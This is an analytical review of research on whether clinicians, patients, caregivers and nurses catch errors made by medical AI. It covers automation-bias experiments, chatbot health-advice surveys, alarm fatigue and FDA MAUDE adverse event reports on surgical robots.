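In interviews, some clinicians worry more about their junior colleagues than about themselves. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) reports that 17 of 22 participants feared AI would give wrong answers with confidence. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance in "the uncertainty in their voice", but that a junior doctor may not feel able to question an AI's confident answer. A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that the software never indicates uncertainty. The trainees in *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* (2026) do not sound especially credulous, though. They also worried about accuracy, and one resident still checked books and research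 pages.

Therefore, probably few clinicians consciously believe that AI never makes mistakes. But people who agree to answer questions about AI may have thought about its faults more than most. And a radiologist can sincerely say that AI makes mistakes while still expecting the program to be right about every scan they read. To learn whether that expectation causes missed errors, researchers have to compare what clinicians think of an AI with what they do when it is wrong.

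### Physicians who followed a false classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made that comparison in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited physicians online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

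The classification was false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

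| | Patients labelled "highly sensitive" | Patients labelled "low sensitivity" | True value for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | No reason to treat them differently |
| **Experiment 1:** effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | No reason to treat anyone |
| **Experiment 2:** effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

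Physicians who followed the labels also produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of them got the drug. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. With about 27 treated patients in the first group and 17 in the second, chance alone would typically make the two recovery rates differ by about 14 percentage points. Someone with good reason to trust the AI could therefore reasonably have kept some trust in it after 60 patients.

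The high ratings for a useless drug are harder to excuse. Physicians' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, so they may have rated how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug added, which would be a mistake about medicine as much as about AI.

In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability after the last patient and filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. The average reliability rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, and neither did those with more positive attitudes. Vinas and colleagues had expected both groups to do so.

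This is weak evidence against the belief view. The result for positive attitudes came fairly close to significance (p = 0.073), and an experiment with 105 people can easily miss a weak link. A physician might also have trusted the AI for the first 40 patients and lost that trust before answering the questions.

Vinas and colleagues add that questionnaires capture only the attitudes people are aware of, and that automatic attitudes may also guide what people do. That could be true, but if physicians don't report a belief, it is hard to test for and probably hard to correct.

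The instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had been validated and was free of errors. If everyone assumed this, the belief could have caused the behaviour without correlating with it, because there would have been no doubters to compare with the believers. The reliability ratings varied, however, with a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, so the physicians did not all consider the AI equally reliable by the end. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have taken the contrary evidence more seriously if the AI had been labelled "experimental", but they did not test this.

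The same researchers had already run similar experiments with lay internet users in 2025, without presenting the classification as an AI's. Those participants also followed the false labels and misjudged the treatment in the same way. They were not doctors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a false classification can mislead people even if they don't think it came from an AI.

### The same advice from a machine and from a colleague

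If the belief view is right, people should accept more wrong advice when they think a machine gave it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and received advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

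Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Estimated accuracy was slightly higher with the human label in both groups, so a small harmful effect of the AI label remains possible.

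The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had given it. Yet they followed it about as much, so their low opinion of the AI gave them no visible protection against wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who these people would be.

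Physicians' ratings of AI advice also vary between experiments. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment with the same two labels. This time, both radiologists and non-radiologists rated the advice higher when they thought it came from an AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment could not show whether this higher opinion would have led them to accept more errors.

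How much people trust an AI may depend largely on which human they compare it with. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) describes three experiments in which people received advice on loan applications, simulated X-rays or a chemical plant, supposedly from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. In the X-ray task, trust scores averaged 82.6 for the human expert, 69.6 for the conventional system and 65.7 for the AI. Participants in that task thought the advice had been right about 77% of the time, when it had been right 90% or 100% of the time.

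These results are close to the opposite of the perfect automation schema. A follow-up, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), added a human novice to the comparison. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. The students in Dzindolet's experiments may have rated automated aids above human ones partly because they pictured the human as no better at the task than themselves. People seem to infer from the label "AI" that an adviser is less competent than an expert.

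Both studies also tested whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake. In the 2022 study, half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation. They trusted their adviser less than the other participants did, but the drop was no larger for a machine than for a human. In the loan task, average trust was 77.7 among those who had seen the error and 81.5 among those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance. In the 2023 study, trust fell after failures and recovered once the advice was reliable again. Rieger and colleagues again found no difference between the machine and human labels.

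Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. Trust may therefore collapse after one visible failure in some tasks, but this is not a general rule.

### Do people who trust AI miss more of its errors?

Some of the best evidence that attitudes matter comes from outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten emissions tables, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

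At least a week earlier, 1,230 of these workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes made fewer corrections, accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, ethnicity, age and time spent on the task.

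The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain the link. For example, people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements might also tend to accept a suggested figure as correct. Liking AI is also different from believing that it never errs.

The sceptical workers also rejected more of the correct figures. A general readiness to reject figures is an advantage when four in seven are wrong, but it may not be with a more accurate AI. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and overrides 15% of correct outputs, while an enthusiast catches 65% and overrides 10%. Their *d′* scores are almost the same, at about 1.7, so they distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones about equally well. If four outputs in seven are wrong, the sceptic judges 79% of outputs correctly and the enthusiast 76%. If only three in a hundred are wrong, the enthusiast judges 89% correctly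 and the sceptic 85%. The sceptic still catches more errors, which could matter more to patients than overall accuracy if a missed error does much more harm than a false override.

Beck and colleagues randomised workers' first experience of the AI, which is close to randomising their belief in it. The first three suggestions were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Three errors in a row should persuade anyone who notices them that the AI is fallible, yet the two groups handled the remaining seven tables in much the same way. Many workers may have missed the early errors, already known that AI makes mistakes, or judged each figure on its merits. Beck and colleagues did not ask how reliable the workers thought the AI was, so it is unclear whether the early errors changed anyone's mind.

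They also required a random half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra effort led these workers to reject fewer suggestions, which lowered both their catch rate and their false override rate. This fits the view that effort explains missed errors, although a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

Workers caught 82% of miswritten figures, such as those with two digits confused, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. They probably missed errors of the second kind because they didn't know the rules well enough, which scepticism about AI would not have changed.

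Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested the link between trust and reliance in clinicians. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion beside their answer. The AI was wrong about five of the images. The dermatologists had read at the start that it was 80% accurate, so anyone who took in the instructions knew that it made mistakes.

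Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI gave its advice more weight. They were more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, but also to abandon a right one when the AI was wrong. So trust can affect whether clinicians catch errors even if they know the machine is fallible. But trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how much weight the dermatologists gave the advice. (The paper gives 24% and 21% for the two kinds of change, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.) The dermatologists also reported their trust after the task, so their experience with the AI may have shaped how much trust they reported.

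When the AI was wrong, dermatologists who had started with the right answer kept it 85.6% of the time. That looks like a very high catch rate, but it leaves out the images that the dermatologist had already got wrong alone. Counting every case in which the AI was wrong gives a different picture:

| | AI was wrong (1,115 cases) | AI was right (4,237 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right before seeing the advice | 569 (51%) | 2,853 (67%) |
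| Dermatologist right after seeing the advice | 490 (44%) | 2,986 (70%) |

The catch rate was therefore 44%, close to that of the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Most of the errors the dermatologists missed were on images they had also misjudged alone. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Changing their view of the AI would not have helped much with the images they misjudged alone, unless it had made them better at recognising skin cancer.

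Ignoring good advice caused far more errors than following bad advice. The dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 1,245 cases, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 82. Their overall accuracy rose by about one point to 65%, while copying the AI would have given 79%. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this resistance, because they answered on a sliding scale and any answer near the middle counted as wrong, so someone could move towards the AI's answer without getting credit for it. Even so, these figures fit better with people trusting AI too little than with people believing in it too much.

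Stated trust can also be unrelated to reliance. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, professional airport screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did, but how much they followed it was unrelated to how much they said they trusted it.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the prediction that people who believe machines are infallible miss more of the machines' errors. People who like or trust AI more sometimes accept more of its mistakes, but among clinicians the link is small or undetectable, and very few clinicians say AI is perfect. Clinicians have not been clearly more willing to accept wrong advice when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human expert, and in Rieger's experiments one failure reduced trust only modestly. None of these experiments changed clinicians'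 beliefs about a machine's error rate and then counted the errors they caught.

A better test would give physicians the same AI outputs, with the same errors, and vary only what they believe about the program. Before they start, random groups would read that the program is never wrong, or that it is wrong once in 1,000, 100 or 10 cases. Each physician would then give their own estimate of its error rate, so that the researchers know whether the message worked. (Some of the messages would have to be false, so the cases should be simulated, and the physicians should learn the truth afterwards.)

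Comparing the four groups can distinguish a belief in infallibility from ordinary trust. Physicians who match their checking to the risk should behave almost the same whether they think the program errs once in 1,000 cases or never. In the earlier example of the radiologist's second look, a check was worth making only if the AI erred more often than once in 300 scans, so both groups would skip it. Their checking should change most between error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If physicians who think the program never errs instead catch far fewer errors than those who think it errs once in 1,000 cases, the belief that a machine cannot err does harm beyond that of ordinary trust.

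Some cases should include a warning sign, such as a sudden, severe headache in a patient whose scan the program marks as clear. Sensible physicians in the "never" and "once in 1,000" groups would behave differently only in such cases.

The researchers could also interrupt half of the physicians in each group with other tasks. If divided attention is the main cause of missed errors, the interrupted physicians should catch fewer errors whatever they believe. To test whether beliefs about machines have any special effect, the researchers could show other physicians the same outputs, with the same stated error rates, but present them as a colleague's work.

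Such an experiment would need each group to review about 390 errors to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. If each physician sees four errors, each group would need nearly 100 physicians, and probably more, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. Testing the four error rates would therefore require about 400 physicians, before adding the interruptions or the colleague.

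The physicians' own estimates of how often the program is wrong might be informative even before the missed errors are counted. If hardly any physicians believe the program is never wrong, even after reading that it never is, the belief is probably too rare to explain why so many clinicians miss an AI's errors.

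## How patients and caregivers check AI

Patients and caregivers, as well as clinicians, supervise AI in care. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash and then decides what to do, often nobody else looks at the answer. Parents do the same when a child has a fever. Nurses, care workers and relatives have to decide whether an alarm means somebody is in trouble.

A doctor can check an AI's answer against years of training. Patients know their own symptoms best, but they often don't know which ones matter. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), half of Americans said they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. A patient at home also has no second reader, unlike a radiologist in the German breast screening programme.

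Patients often never learn whether an AI's advice was right. In a March poll, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 58% of American adults who had asked an AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider about it, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Many of the others presumably had minor questions, but they had little chance of discovering a mistake. If a cough clears up by itself after bad advice, the advice will seem to have worked, so the patient's trust in the AI won't collapse as it can after a visible failure.

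Patients are even less able to check an AI that their doctor uses. Nearly half of American adults are unsure whether AI has already been used in their care, according to a Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026) reports that more than half are open to AI analysing scans and lab tests if a professional supervises it. They are relying on the clinician to catch the AI's errors, and may not know how many errors clinicians miss.

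### Use and trust in surveys

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. This last use is probably the riskiest, because a falsely reassured patient may never reach anyone who could correct the mistake. In a separate poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consult AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

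In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had asked an AI about their physical health trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it, or trying it may have increased their trust.

Even so, few users seem to think chatbots are close to perfect. In an earlier Pew survey, only 18% rated them extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. *Trust robots over doctors?* (Talker News, 2026) describes a commercial survey in which one American in seven trusted chatbots as much as a doctor. That trust need not mean they think chatbots are infallible, since most people know that doctors make mistakes.

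People also use AI without trusting it much. The KFF figures imply that this was true of about three in ten of those who asked it about their physical health. Monthly use of AI for health nearly doubled, but over roughly the same period the share of Americans open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% to 42%, according to HealthDay News' *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). The two trends are compatible, since someone may be happy to ask a chatbot about a lab result but not want their hospital to rely on one.

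Young adults show a similar split over mental health. In KFF's March poll, 28% of those under 30 had asked an AI about their mental health in the past year. Yet 41% of this age group told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and only 23% thought the opposite. (The users and the pessimists may be different people.)

Using a source that one does not fully trust can be sensible if the alternatives are worse. In KFF's March poll, 65% of AI health users gave speed as a major reason for using it, 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or no advice at all.

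Whether low trust protects people depends on whether they check the answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the chatbot's advice and 30 had followed it, so at least 18 had followed it without cross-checking. Respondents were less likely to cross-check or follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The sample is small, and chatbots have become much more popular since the survey.

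Some people may not check an AI's answer because they believe they can spot a false one by reading it. In KFF's later poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from an AI was true or false, as were 69% of monthly users. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information on any subject is accurate.

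### Judging answers from doctors and from AI

Experiments suggest that this confidence is misplaced. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians assessed the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. An answer could count as inaccurate if three physicians marked it "maybe" and none marked it wrong, so not all of the inaccurate answers were dangerous.

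The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 lay people. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, although their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5.

In the second experiment, participants rated answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
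|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants clearly rated accurate AI answers above doctors' answers for validity and trustworthiness. The gaps between inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers could be due to chance, as could all the differences in what people said they would do. A fair summary is that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) therefore goes too far when its headline adds "even when it's wrong".

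They were also poor at telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. They rejected 13% of the inaccurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones, a *d′* of about 0.5, where zero means no ability to tell them apart.

The quality of the writing may explain these ratings. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. A belief in infallible machines cannot explain the ratings, because participants did not know which answers came from a machine.

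In the third experiment, participants read that all their answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with an AI's help. The labels mostly made little difference. However, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, which is the opposite of what the belief view predicts. For inaccurate AI answers, the doctor label had no clear effect.

The participants only imagined being patients, and real worry might make people more careful or more eager for an answer. GPT-3 was also much less accurate than current chatbots, which should give fewer bad answers, though these will probably read at least as well as GPT-3's.

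### How a fluent explanation changes lay judgement

Many chatbots explain their answers, which might help people notice mistakes. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly 800 people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every image both with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for ten images and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and how confident the AI was. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

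| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. That is a real warning sign for melanoma, so a lay person had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had read a written explanation.

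On average, the written explanation still helped most, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table held for a less accurate AI, the written explanation would help more than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Across all four groups, accuracy rose by about 11 points for harmless moles and, by implication, only about one point for melanomas.

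Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but they would have done better by copying the AI, which scored 83.3% alone. Participants who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8% without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. The people who deferred most therefore had the most to gain from deferring, but were also the least able to notice when the AI was wrong.

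Wrong predictions barely changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians in the study, so they seemed much more resistant. But they had a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to lose. A physician who was wrong both before and after seeing a wrong prediction did not catch the error, even though their accuracy stayed the same.

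A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The share of students who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of physicians. This supports Xu's view that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as evidence. But the difference is modest, and students may also have failed on the images the AI got wrong because they did not recognise the disease.

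### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

To get good advice from a chatbot, a patient has to describe the problem well. A trial in *Nature Medicine* suggests that this step often goes wrong. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes how nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was probably wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some had a chatbot to help them, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a web search or their own judgement.

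Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users identified a relevant condition in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44%. The control group did at least as well. But the same models did well on standard tests without human users.

The researchers found that people often did not know what to tell the chatbot, and that small changes in wording could produce very different answers. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Someone who mentions the night out but not how suddenly the pain began might get advice about a hangover. That advice could be reasonable for the question as typed, so checking it against a reliable website would not reveal that an important detail was missing.

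Chatbots also mixed good and bad recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart. Scepticism about AI alone would not have solved this, because someone who distrusts the whole answer still does not know which part to ignore.

The trial does not show that chatbots led to worse decisions than a web search did. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and one of the three models, GPT-4o, is now old (Reuters, 2026). A chatbot that interviews the patient, as AMIE did in the Boston clinic, might avoid the problem of missing information.

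### Parents and nurses

Research on parents covers their opinions of AI much more than their ability to catch its errors. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, young people with rheumatic diseases and their parents doubted that ChatGPT was accurate enough for healthcare. One participant thought "it could be easy to get it wrong" in a medical context. But a parent who knows that AI can make mistakes may still not recognise a wrong dose.

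In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, 64 doctors rated ten of the chatbot's answers about children's coughs. General paediatricians gave the answers a median trustworthiness rating of 7.15, compared with 6.00 from specialists in children's lungs. The general paediatricians also rated the answers less dangerous, at 3.30 compared with the specialists' 4.85. If the specialists saw risks that the others missed, parents would probably miss more. This evidence is indirect, however, because no parents took part, and the specialists may simply have been stricter.

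Other researchers test chatbots without involving parents. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, assessed answers to 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency. Such work can estimate how often parents will encounter errors, but not how often they will notice them.

In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, some of the nurses interviewed worried that relying too much on AI could weaken their clinical judgement, especially when its output is wrong. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites earlier reviews that linked overreliance to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of checking. This fits the view that attention and effort explain missed errors, but there is little direct evidence of how many AI errors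 nurses catch.

### Alarms that nobody answers

People can miss an emergency because they trust an alarm too little. People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a nurse who responded to eight of them would find about one patient with sepsis. The nurse would have good reason to doubt the next alert, but that doubt could delay treatment for a patient who needed it.

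*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI at the bedside, reports that technically accurate tools brought no benefit when they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue. It also reports that sepsis programs performed much worse across real hospitals than during development.

Alerts can help when staff have a good way to act on them. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,938 patients at one American hospital that used an AI to warn staff when a patient might be getting worse. The study linked the intervention to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed an emergency response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. It was not a randomised trial. The figure also reflects staff decisions as well as patients' health,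 because staff decide when to call the team or move a patient.

Evidence is most limited for care workers who answer fall alarms and for families who use home sensors or care robots. Researchers have planted errors and counted how many radiologists noticed them, but similar experiments are hard to find in these settings. Simple arithmetic can at least show what such experiments should look for.

Suppose a care home has 40 residents who each fall twice a year. Its sensors detect 95% of falls, and each resident's sensor gives a false alarm every ten days. (All the numbers here are invented.) Staff will hear about 28 false alarms a week and one or two real ones, so only about one alarm in 20 means someone has fallen. If each visit takes three minutes, staff spend about an hour answering alarms for every fall they find. Most homes would probably consider that worthwhile, but a lone night worker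 with two alarms sounding at once may have to ignore one.

If tired staff answer only 80% of alarms promptly, 76% of the residents who fall get quick help. A less sensitive sensor that detects 85% of falls but gives half as many false alarms might let staff answer 95% of alarms promptly. About 81% of the residents who fall would then get quick help, so the sensor with the higher detection rate would be the worse choice.

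Care workers discover a fall detector's false alarm as soon as they reach the room, but they discover a missed fall only when someone happens to find the resident. A worker may therefore learn to doubt the alarm when it sounds and still rely on it too much when it is silent.

At home, a caregiver may reasonably take a fall sensor's silence to mean that no one has fallen, as long as the sensor works. If the caregiver's mother falls twice a year and the sensor misses one fall in 20, it will miss about one fall every ten years. If the sensor is also unplugged one day in 20, it will miss about one every five years, and roughly half of the missed falls will happen while it is unplugged. Testing the sensor every morning would help the caregiver notice that it is off, but knowing that it detects 95% of falls would not.

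## What adverse event reports from robotic and AI-guided surgery show

Researchers can plant errors in a set of mammograms, but not in an operation on a real patient, so what the public knows about surgeons and faulty machines comes largely from reports filed after a problem. The main US collection is MAUDE, a database where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of suspected device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions. These reports clearly show that machines fail during operations, but it is much harder to learn from them whether surgeons trust the machines too much.

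### How a report reaches MAUDE

If a navigation screen shows a surgeon's instrument in the wrong place and the patient is seriously injured, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. The manufacturer must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, if its device may have caused or contributed to the harm. However, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events study says* (2025) describes a study of about 4.4 million reports in which manufacturers were often late. Clinicians, patients and relatives can also file reports but don't have to.

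If the surgeon notices the wrong position in time and the patient is unharmed, the hospital does not have to report anything. The manufacturer has to report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only if it hears about the malfunction. Errors that surgeons catch are therefore less likely to reach MAUDE than errors they miss.

This can make the reports very misleading. Suppose a display is wrong in 100 operations, and surgeons notice the error in 90 of them and injure the patient in the other 10. If half of the injuries are reported but only 2% of the caught errors are, MAUDE will receive about five reports of injuries and two of caught errors. Someone reading those seven reports might conclude that surgeons catch fewer than a third of the errors, when they catch 90%. Real reports are similarly lopsided. *From model failure to system harm*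 cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and only 4% near misses.

A report names the device and gives the type of event, codes for what went wrong, the occupation of the person who first reported it, and whether the manufacturer examined the device. It can also include a description of the event and the manufacturer's comments. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists all the fields, and none records how often hospitals use the device or whether the user checked its output. The FDA warns there that a report does not prove that the device caused the event, and that the reports should not be used to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices.

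Even the existing fields are often empty. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on AI devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. The reports included two deaths, both of people who used a home blood glucose monitor, but neither report gave any reason to think the monitor was responsible.

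More than 98% of the 943 reports concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices may be unusually faulty or popular, or their manufacturers may report more diligently. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events for 36 of 691 AI devices, and none for the other 655.

Some AI failures cannot be seen in a report about one patient. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program greatly overestimates the risk, but no individual result is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy.

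### How much surgical robots decide

Most surgical robots have little autonomy, though the word "robot" suggests a machine that acts on its own. The most widely used one, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, turns the hand movements of a surgeon sitting at a console into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, rated the autonomy of 49 robots on a scale from 1 to 5. They put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control. Four were at level 2 and could carry out a preprogrammed action, such as removing prostate tissue with a water jet along a planned path. Three were at level 3 and could also draw up a plan for the individual patient. One of these, TSolution One, plans a knee or hip operation and then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches. None was at level 4 or 5, and the FDA's documents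 mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49.

The ratings depend on the scale. *Surgery 4.0* places both bone-cutting robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4. In both cases, though, the surgeon approves the settings or plan in advance and supervises while the machine carries it out. This is much closer to supervising an AI than operating a da Vinci is.

Surgeons rely on a da Vinci robot to move as instructed, show an accurate picture and deliver electric current only where intended. It doesn't give them diagnoses or recommendations. Reports about it can therefore show how surgeons cope with faulty equipment, but they are only indirect evidence of how surgeons would respond to wrong advice from an AI.

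### Robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 listed another type of event or none. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, so there were roughly 609 reports per 100,000 operations, including 80 reported injuries and 8 reported deaths.

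The most common specific problem, with 1,557 cases, was burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient. In almost all of these cases, the team had to interrupt the operation to look for the pieces. Another 1,111 reports concerned sparks from instruments or damage to their protective covers, and 193 of these involved injuries. In 1,078 cases, instruments moved without a command, did not work or were not recognised by the system. System errors accounted for 536 reports, and lost or blurred video for 275.

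These rates don't measure a patient's real risk. Hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in about 3% of robotic operations on average, over six times the 0.46% in MAUDE. Reporting habits also changed. Reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer altered its reporting practices in 2012 and the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. Reported injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007.

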